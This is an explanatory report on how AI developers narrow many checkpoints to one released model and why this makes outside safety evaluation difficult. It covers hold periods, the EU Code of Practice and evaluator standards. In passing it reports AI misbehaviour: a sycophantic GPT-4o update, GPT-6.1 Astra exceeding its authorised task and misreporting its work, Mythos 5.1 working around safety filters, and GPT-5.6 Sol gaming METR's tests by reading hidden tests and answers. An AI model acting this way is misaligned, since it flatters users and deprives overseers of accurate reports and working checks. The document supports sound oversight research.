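# Release candidates and outside audits: the difficulty of giving evaluators a fixed AI model to test

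## What outside evaluators test, and why they need a fixed model

Companies that build the most capable AI models often let outside organisations examine a new model before its release. The examiners look for abilities that could do great harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or planning work with dangerous viruses. They also look for bad tendencies, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. But a developer trains many versions of a model and often chooses which one to release only in the last days before launch. Outside evaluators therefore tend to test a version that the public never uses, or to test the final version in a hurry.

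### The model and the product

An AI model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with a program that combines them with a user's input to compute a reply. Training adjusts the weights, and the developer saves copies of them along the way, called checkpoints. Anyone who runs the same program on the same checkpoint with the same settings is running the same model. Further training changes the weights and so produces a different model, though the difference may be too small for a user to notice.

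Training begins with a long run on text, in which the model learns to predict what comes next. In post-training, which is all the training that follows, the developer reinforces good answers and successful work on tasks such as programming, and trains the model to refuse certain requests. Because a developer can repeat post-training with different data and recipes, it produces most of the versions the developer later chooses from. A release candidate is a checkpoint that the developer would release if it passes the remaining checks.

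One variant, the helpful-only version, has no trained refusals and is usually not released to the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines it as a model that answers any request, even a harmful one. Evaluators use it to measure what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals in order to misuse it.

Customers use a product in which the developer has placed safeguards around the model's weights: filters that block dangerous questions or answers, monitors that look for misuse, and rules about who may use what. Other settings matter too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the standing instructions that the developer gives the model, the tools it can operate, its memory, and the routing of requests among several models. A developer can change any of these without changing the weights, and each change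 may raise or lower the product's risk. A model with worrying abilities can be fairly safe behind strong controls. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm once a developer builds it into software that chains many steps and tools together.

### Who the evaluators are

An external evaluator is a private or government organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. The field is small, and two government institutes and a handful of specialised groups do most of the work.

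METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that mainly tests how much an AI system can do on its own. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. Its *Our Current Policy Positions* focuses on the ability to evade human oversight and control, for example by deceiving the user or the designer. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests whether a model could help someone work with dangerous pathogens, and OpenAI has used its Virology Capabilities Test as a benchmark. Transluce is another member of this small group of evaluators. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the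 spotlight* (2026), the group mainly assesses capabilities and risks and flags cases in which the technology behaves badly.

The two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, run a wider range of tests. In November 2024, under their earlier names, they published the results of their first joint pre-release test, which covered an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes tests of biological, cyber and software abilities. The model solved 90% of the cyber tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. On biological research questions it scored below human experts, but surpassed them in some instances when given bioinformatics tools. The institutes also used prompts to try to get around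 the model's refusals, and got answers that it should have withheld.

### Three kinds of work that all go by the name of auditing

People in the field use "audit", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous outside checks of a developer's systems, practices and claims, with deep access to non-public information, and consider that most existing work falls short of this. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) had earlier sorted audits into five categories: evaluations of the AI system itself, and audits of training design, deployment, security and governance. A coarser division, based on what the evaluator needs access to, is more useful here. Some evaluators test what a model can do, some test what it tends to do, and some review the developer's own argument that the model is safe.

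Capability testing tries to find the most a model can do when a competent person is trying to draw it out. Evaluators testing OpenAI's models for cyber and biology capabilities used versions with and without safeguards, because a filter that blocks an answer also hides whether the model could have produced it. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also asked biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

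This kind of test needs a model that stays the same while the test runs, but not necessarily the weights that customers will get. A helpful-only version has different weights, so an evaluator who tests one is inferring that refusal training hides an ability without removing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, offers some support for this inference, reporting that such training often makes only shallow changes and leaves harmful capabilities accessible. The inference is riskier when a score is close to a danger threshold, because a small difference between two versions could change the verdict. The Forum singles out results near a threshold as the ones most worth repeating, and notes that a repeat may require a near-identical model version, along with the original prompts and scoring rules.

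Behaviour testing tolerates less difference between the tested model and the released one. The evaluator wants to know what the model does when nobody is pushing it towards its limit: whether it lies about its work, whether it underperforms on purpose when it detects a test (called sandbagging), and whether it refuses what it should refuse. Post-training shapes these habits, and it is also what differs between release candidates. A clean result for a checkpoint from three weeks ago may therefore hold for the released model, but somebody has to show that it does. An evaluator who is also attacking the safeguards needs more than the weights. For this adversarial testing, the Frontier Model Forum recommends access to a model with representative safeguards in place, since an attack's failure against last month's filter is weak evidence that it would fail against this month's.

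The remaining kind of work relies on documents and people. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use, and an outside reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion without running the model. OpenAI arranged roughly this sort of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published for anyone to download. A malicious user might retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks, so OpenAI retrained it that way itself to see how bad the worst case was. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing methods and results with outside assessors and changed the final procedure in response to their advice. SecureBio is doing comparable work for Anthropic by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August 2026 risk report, according to NDTV's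 *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Reviews can also cover the company as a whole. In November 2026 METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's AI development was moving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on the evidence METR had: benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress, and interviews with researchers. The study did not focus on a single checkpoint, so a change of release candidate halfway through would not have spoiled it. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks for this broader scope, covering training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices as well as the systems themselves.

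This breadth is useful because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, it matters whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model is running. Evaluators who review procedures can still run into the problem of versions, because a safety case usually contains test results from a particular checkpoint. If the developer then releases a different one, the reviewer has approved an argument about the wrong model, unless the argument explains why the results still hold.

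### Why the object of a test has to stay fixed

The most basic reason evaluators need a fixed model is repeatability. A second evaluator, or the same one a week later, should be able to rerun the test and get about the same result. This is hard even when the model stays the same, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model has even odds of solving each of 100 tasks. Two runs on identical weights will differ by seven percentage points or more roughly one time in three, just by chance. If the developer may also have swapped the checkpoint between runs, the evaluator can't tell whether a difference comes from chance or from a real change in the model. Combining the runs doesn't solve the problem, because the combined score may not match either version. For example, fifty tasks on a version that solves 40% of them and fifty on a version that solves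 60% give an average of 50%.

The obstacles to evaluation that Brundage and colleagues list include model updates during the evaluation period that invalidate earlier results, and providers substituting a weaker or compressed model under heavy load without notice. They add that outsiders have few ways to notice such changes. Most evaluators can only send inputs through the developer's programming interface and read the outputs. They never see the weights, so they have to rely on the developer's assurance that the model is fixed.

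The result also has to apply to the model people will use. A developer has many models at once, including checkpoints, post-training variants, internal research models, preview builds for partners, and versions for particular customers. An evaluator can be right about one of them and still mislead readers about the rest. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to verify that the system they tested matches the one on offer, including its configuration. At the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At the second level, which requires months of work and deeper access, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the two models' outputs.

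Even if the tested model is identical to the one launched, the match won't last, because developers keep changing their products. UK AISI describes a fuller testing regime in which evaluators would test again after significant updates to the model, after further training for a specialised field, or when the developer lets the model take in longer inputs or connects it to new tools such as web search. Only the first two necessarily involve new weights, so an evaluator who wants a finding to stay true also needs to know about changes to the surrounding system.

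When an evaluator publishes results, a product name is not enough to identify the model tested. In their joint 2024 test, the two institutes compared the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an earlier model of the same name, and the newer one did better on the non-expert cyber tasks. A statement that "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" had reached a certain score would have been true of only one of them. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certification specify the model version, the safety configuration and how users get access, with criteria for which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation.

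Evaluators also have a reason besides accuracy to want the final weights, because the checkpoint they test can determine whether they need permission to publish. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. One agreement treats unreleased models, including "versions and snapshots thereof", and their outputs as confidential, and requires written approval before the assessor publishes. Another exempts findings from non-commercial research on the version available to the general public. Under terms like these, an evaluator who tested an early checkpoint could need permission to report something that a user of the released model might publish freely.

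### The conflict and three answers to it

Evaluators need a model that doesn't change during testing and an access window, the period in which they can use it before release, that is long enough for serious tests. But the developer is still improving the model and comparing candidates, and the longer this work continues, the less time remains for anyone to examine the result. Starting the tests earlier gives evaluators more time but reduces carry-over, the extent to which a result on one checkpoint holds for another.

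One answer is a hold period, in which the developer finishes the model, leaves the weights unchanged for a set time, and releases it only after outside review. Another is embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to internal systems and can follow the candidates as they emerge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluation, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The third answer is for outsiders to assess the developer's models, safeguards and practices on a regular schedule that isn't tied to releases.

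## How a developer narrows many checkpoints to one released model

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described parts of how they narrow many checkpoints to one released model. The steps overlap, and a developer may repeat some of them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that leads up to the release decision.

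### From training runs to release candidates

Post-training starts from a base model, the product of the long first training run on text. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem on a ChatGPT update it withdrew, describes the steps that follow. OpenAI first trains the base model to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may score correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves, and OpenAI is always trying out new signals.

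Developers do much of this work in parallel. For a typical update, OpenAI's staff test many small changes to the training separately, combine them into one updated model, and evaluate that model for launch. The company released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year. The combined model is new, so good results for each change alone don't guarantee that it will perform well.

Developers also save checkpoints during each run and test some of them while training continues. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer usually publishes at launch), Anthropic tested several checkpoints with broad safety training, several helpful-only ones, and the final release candidate to see how dangerous capabilities developed during training. To check for sandbagging, Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts from four different sets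 of weights: two partly trained checkpoints, the final one, and a helpful-only one. Another Claude model graded the transcripts, and researchers read the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging, so this finding about "Opus 4.6" rests on evidence from all four sets of weights.

Automated tests are the natural first filter because a developer can run them cheaply on every serious candidate. OpenAI uses large sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treats the scores as a rough guide to how useful the model will be. At this stage, it tests safety mainly by checking for direct harm that a malicious user could do. If a model may be among the most capable yet, OpenAI also checks whether it could contribute to severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and asks people inside and outside the company to attack the model.

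### Trials by staff and customers

People then try out the candidates that score well. At OpenAI, specialists in model behaviour talk to each new model before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks". If the model still looks like an improvement, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small share of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some of the public therefore uses a model before OpenAI has decided to release it.

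Anthropic's staff use early versions of a model for their own work, sometimes for weeks. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, the first early version became available internally on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic published the card on 7 April. Early signs in training worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had done so. Some of the troubling behaviour described in the card comes from early internal versions, but the test results come from the final checkpoint unless otherwise noted.

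Long internal use can expose faults that a standard test would miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies. If a fault appears once in 10,000 replies, a test of 500 replies has about a 5% chance of including at least one case.

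Selected customers test the model later still. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four companies tried Opus 4.6 days before its public release. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, ran its own benchmark and had experienced lawyers use the model on legal tasks. The app-building service bolt.new told its testers to keep their first impressions to themselves so they wouldn't influence one another. Engineers at Lovable, another app builder, ran benchmarks and then built apps to find where the model failed.

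Anthropic says these customers tested "pre-production research models" and that their assessments directly shape the version it ships. If that is literally true, the choice was still open a few days before launch. The piece is promotional, though, and one of the Shopify engineers it quotes had little feedback to give. Anthropic also doesn't explain whether customers' comments led it to choose another checkpoint, train the model further, or only adjust settings around it. The difference matters a lot to an external evaluator, because only adjusting the settings leaves the weights unchanged.

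### Late fixes, safeguards and the release decision

A developer who finds a fault late can train the model again, which produces a new checkpoint, or change the product around the model, which is faster. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its own chat product, safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's messages) improved how the model handled harmful requests. Earlier tests of the weights remain valid after a fix like this, but evaluators would need to repeat any test of the whole product.

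A developer can also release one model as two products with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 is for the public and has filters that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser filters. Anthropic set Fable 5.1's cyber filters to block some harmless requests too, as a safety margin. In its own tests, Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to see what the model could do and Fable 5.1 to see what ordinary users would experience.

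Work on safeguards continues after the weights are final. According to the changelog of its card for the preceding pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic revised the description of a safeguard against certain AI development work. The safeguard now passes requests to an Opus model. Anthropic also removed a footnote about how models behaved under the earlier version, because the footnote no longer applied.

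In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model, and it can choose a limited release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, although its safety policy didn't require this restriction. In early 2025, OpenAI could block a launch if the model failed a test of whether a malicious user could do direct harm with it. The company used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress over time than to block launches.

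### How a faulty GPT-4o update passed its checks

OpenAI had to withdraw an April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days, even though it had gone through the company's usual checks. The update made the model sycophantic, leading it to flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they made the model more flattering. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It reports no experiment that removes one change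 at a time, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related behaviour. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

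The A/B test was a weak check here because, like the training, it relied partly on whether users approved of the answers. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both. A test that did not depend on user approval, such as a count of how often the model endorses a plainly bad plan, would have been more likely to expose the fault.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that desirable qualities such as supportiveness can have unintended side effects.

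OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI had outsiders attack only its most capable models and risky new kinds of product, so an update it considered minor may never have reached an external evaluator.

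### Why the choice falls late

Candidates usually have different strengths, which makes it hard for a developer to choose one early. Developers seldom publish comparisons between candidates, but comparisons between released models illustrate the problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 went along with human misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. It also declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Nobody can tell from test scores alone which mix of strengths and faults is better. Someone has to decide how much each fault matters, and that person will want to see as many results as possible first.

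Fixes add to the delay because they can cause new faults, as happened with the GPT-4o update, which began as a set of improvements. A developer who retrains a candidate to fix one problem has to repeat at least some of the tests for all the others, and may find that the older candidate was better.

Developers also want to include their newest training. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and gives their knowledge cutoff as June 2026. It therefore had at most three months after the newest events the models learned about to finish training, compare versions, test the final one and set the safeguards. A developer that fixed the weights a month earlier would be selling a model a month behind what it could make, a disadvantage that a competitor who didn't wait would avoid.

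A developer can always save new training for the next release, so none of this makes a late choice technically necessary. The wait may not be long, since GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks.

### The late rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also reject a model altogether shortly before its launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. OpenAI's developer conference was the next day, and Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) describes the model as ready for the conference.

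OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with work outside its authorised task without asking, and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the newspaper didn't identify the evaluations.

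The same model had improved in another way, by becoming less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. Jain spoke of a trade-off, and Mint presents it as a choice between a more persistent model and one that stays within its authority. The press accounts don't establish that the same training caused both effects, though a model that has learned not to give up may also learn not to stop and ask.

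By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had seldom treated the results of its deception tests as a reason to stop a launch. Here it gave deception and overstepping as its reasons for stopping one, which fits the promise it made after the GPT-4o update. But this is only one case, and OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny at the time because its agents had broken into outside computer systems.

Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI confirmed it had cancelled the model's release and gave no new date. An outside team that had spent September testing GPT-6.1 Astra would therefore have produced a report on a model that no customer received. The work might still have been useful, because OpenAI is continuing the model as a line of research, according to Xataka, and later models may build on it.

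### What late selection means for an evaluator

An invented example illustrates the evaluator's problem. Suppose a developer has five candidates two weeks before launch, three candidates five business days before, and one with two business days to go. A full outside evaluation takes ten business days. At each stage, the remaining candidates are equally likely to be released. The evaluator has one team, which picks a candidate at random and stays with it.

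| Start of testing | Live candidates | Chance of testing the released model | Business days available | Average days spent on the released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before launch | 5 | 1 in 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Five business days before | 3 | 1 in 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Two business days before | 1 | Certain | 2 | 2 |

With these numbers, waiting gains the evaluator almost nothing on average. A team that starts early has a one in five chance of completing a full test on the right model, while a team that waits is sure to have the right model but can complete only a fifth of the test. A short test may catch an obvious fault, but it is much less useful for finding an ability that takes a week of skilled work to draw out.

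The evaluator could test all five candidates at once, which would guarantee covering the released model if the developer made no further changes. This would take fifty team-days instead of ten, with forty spent on models that the developer then discards. How much of that work is wasted depends on how well results carry over from one checkpoint to another. If the developer retrains the chosen candidate to make a late fix, the released weights will not be among the five tested. With a one in four chance of such retraining in the last week, the chance of having tested the released weights falls to 75% for an evaluator who tests all five candidates and to 15% for an evaluator who tests only one.

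The developer could easily improve the evaluator's odds of testing the released model by telling them which candidate is most likely to be released. If that candidate has a 60% chance, a team that tests it is three times as likely to have tested the released model as a team that picks a candidate at random.

### Why the winner needs a fresh test

Picking the candidate with the highest score also tends to inflate the published result. Suppose five candidates are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any given task in a 100-task test. The highest of their five scores will average about 56%, by luck alone. A developer who picks that candidate and publishes its score will overstate its ability by about six percentage points on average, even if the developer is honest. With 400 tasks, the overstatement shrinks to about three points. It also shrinks when the candidates differ in quality,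 because the highest score is then more likely to belong to the best model.

The same thing happens when a developer chooses the candidate that seems safest. If all five candidates deceive the user in 4% of conversations, and the developer tests each in 200 conversations, the average candidate will deceive in eight of them. The candidate that does best will deceive in about five, so the developer would report a rate of roughly 2.5% for a model whose true rate is 4%.

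The remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again, preferably on new tasks, and to report only the new result. Rerunning the old tasks corrects for a single lucky run, but the checkpoint may still happen to suit those tasks. The new test can't start until the checkpoint is chosen, so it has to fit into the last few days before release, along with everything else.

Selection bias affects the scores the developer used to choose a model and any scores correlated with them. If an external evaluator runs its own tests and the developer doesn't use the results to compare candidates, the chosen model's score is as trustworthy as any other model's. If the developer does use them, the results acquire the same bias. An evaluator who tests several candidates and reports on each along the way would therefore benefit from withholding some tests until the choice is final.

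### What developers do not disclose

Outsiders can reconstruct the general sequence but seldom the history of a particular model. In the passages on model evaluations in its cards for Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1, Anthropic doesn't say how many candidates there were or when it finalized the weights. In the Fable 5.1 card, it writes that external evaluators test "different iterations of the model", for example with or without training to refuse harmful requests. This general statement doesn't specify how much each iteration differed from the released model.

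OpenAI was more candid than most developers in its account of the GPT-4o update, since it described an internal disagreement and admitted that it made the wrong decision. But OpenAI didn't disclose how many candidates it compared, how long each check took, or how the rejected versions scored, so readers can't tell whether it had a version that flattered users less.

Sometimes a developer doesn't explain why it held back an entire model. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz guesses that the model might be specialised for internal work, or too capable or dangerous to release.

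Developers have some reason for this secrecy. ETV Bharat reports that when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's analysis of Anthropic's pace of development, Sam McCandlish argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument would apply to training recipes, and perhaps to detailed scores that reveal which recipe worked. It is much weaker for the number of candidates and the date of the final choice, because a competitor would learn very little from them.

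A developer could let outsiders identify a checkpoint without showing them the weights. annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes that developers file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and any change to the weights gives a different one. An auditor could compare the released model's hash with those on file to find out when that checkpoint was first registered and whether it was the one the evaluators had tested.

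## The case for holding the finished model for outside review

When a developer announces that outside experts have tested its new model, customers will take this to mean the weights they are about to use. If the experts tested an earlier checkpoint, customers can rely on the results only if nothing relevant changed afterwards. Usually only the developer knows what changed, so the public has to take the word of the company that the test was meant to check. The main reason to want a hold period is that it lets experts test the released weights, so the public doesn't have to trust the developer's account of later changes.

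Supporters of hold periods can still value earlier tests. Evaluators can use early candidates to write and debug their tests and decide which abilities deserve most attention, then run the finished tests on the final weights. The hold also gives them time to run a fresh test on the winning candidate to correct its inflated score.

### Who pays for a late choice

Without a hold period, the developer sets a launch date and the evaluator gets whatever time remains after the developer chooses the final model. If the launch is on day 60, a developer that chooses on day 55 leaves five days for testing. Training for three more days cuts that to two days without delaying the launch. With a 20-day hold, the launch comes 20 days after the choice, so three more days of training delay the launch by three days and the evaluator still has 20 days to test.

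The developer can still choose its release candidate late if it thinks the improvement is worth delaying the launch. It is best placed to judge this because it knows how fast its candidates are improving and what it would lose by launching later.

This arrangement works less well when evaluators find a fault. If they find one on day 15 and retraining restarts the hold, the developer loses 15 days by repairing the weights, so it may prefer to cover the fault with a filter or argue that it is harmless. A sensible rule would allow a shorter repeat test after a narrow repair. But then someone has to decide which repairs are narrow, and the public is again relying on a judgment that nothing else changed.

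### What the European Code requires

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models because of what it calls systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how a company can meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Developers that don't sign it must still comply with the Act, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

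Signatories to the Code commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They must bring in qualified external evaluators for it unless the model is similar to one already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable. The evaluators must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) at one point calls the 20 days a requirement, which overstates it, since a signatory could defend a shorter period for a routine test.

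The 20 days can also begin before the developer chooses the final model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during that time, leaving evaluators with a version too different from the released one. A longer window may not solve this problem unless the developer also freezes the model.

The Code defines "model" broadly. The term generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A signatory therefore can't test only a cautious chat version while selling a more capable one. But it doesn't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". A developer could rely on this clause to reuse a biology test of a three-week-old release candidate, so the Code doesn't require a test of the exact released weights.

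The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models is stricter. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than a reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur, or know of any difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model together, shows that the largest is safe, and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one.

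A developer would find it hard to use this exemption to swap candidates late, because the reference model must either have been on sale before the Code appeared or have completed the full assessment, with a report to the Commission's AI Office. A developer couldn't give candidate A to outside testers, release a stronger candidate B, and excuse B from testing because it resembles A, unless A had already completed that assessment. The exemption is less reliable for faults that nobody is measuring. Quick ability benchmarks would have missed the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, and the exemption's condition on tendencies applies only to known differences.

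The duty to test continues after launch. A developer must update its report if more post-training, new tools or extra computing power materially undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. If the cause is a deliberate change that the developer plans to sell, it must complete a new full assessment before selling it. Developers do change models' weights after launch. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the comparison scores for older models come from their latest versions, and OpenAI warns that these may differ from the scores it published at launch.

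A signatory acting in good faith can also send the AI Office an interim report at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later, so the regulator may not see the complete evidence until the model is already in use. After launch, signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similar-model exemption applies. The developer can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. This arrangement lets outsiders test the released model without delaying its launch, but the public is exposed to the model during the test.

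### AEF-1 and the government institutes

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists its first version as updated on 4 December 2025. The Forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, Transluce and RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The endorsement gives AEF-1 some weight, but the standard is still voluntary for developers and evaluators.

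AEF-1 uses the same figure as the Code but applies it more narrowly. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen quotes AEF-1 as saying that evaluators often need at least 20 business days for "substantially novel systems", which would exclude a small update to an existing model. Charnock and colleagues quote AEF-1's requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator could reasonably argue that checking a claim about how the released model behaves requires access to the released weights. But Charnock and colleagues observe that neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies concretely when an evaluator needs each kind of access.

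The US and UK government institutes also test models before release, by arrangement with the developers. UK AISI prioritizes misuse, models' ability to act autonomously, and effects on society, including whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs. The institutes have sometimes had far less than 20 days for testing. For Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI had three working days and CAISI had one week, according to a list by miclchen, who had an AI model compile it and then spot-checked it.

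UK AISI also lists the discovery of new ways to draw out a model's abilities or get around its safeguards as a reason to test again. So even if the tested and released weights are identical, the results apply only to the methods known at the time of testing.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: the right weights but no firm measurement

METR had the exact weights when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced as its flagship in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning the model writes before a reply. It also gave METR a guide to running the model in OpenAI's programming software and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

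METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In some submissions, Sol included code to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

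The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting an attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

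METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly better than other leading models at software and research work, and that it fell short of the highest danger level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it wasn't based on METR's own measurement of the final checkpoint.

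A hold period would have helped only if it had been long enough to repair the tests. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. With several more weeks on the same weights, it could have closed the loopholes, rewritten the instructions and run the long tasks again. If the weights had changed in the meantime, METR couldn't have told whether a new result came from the better tests or from the new model.

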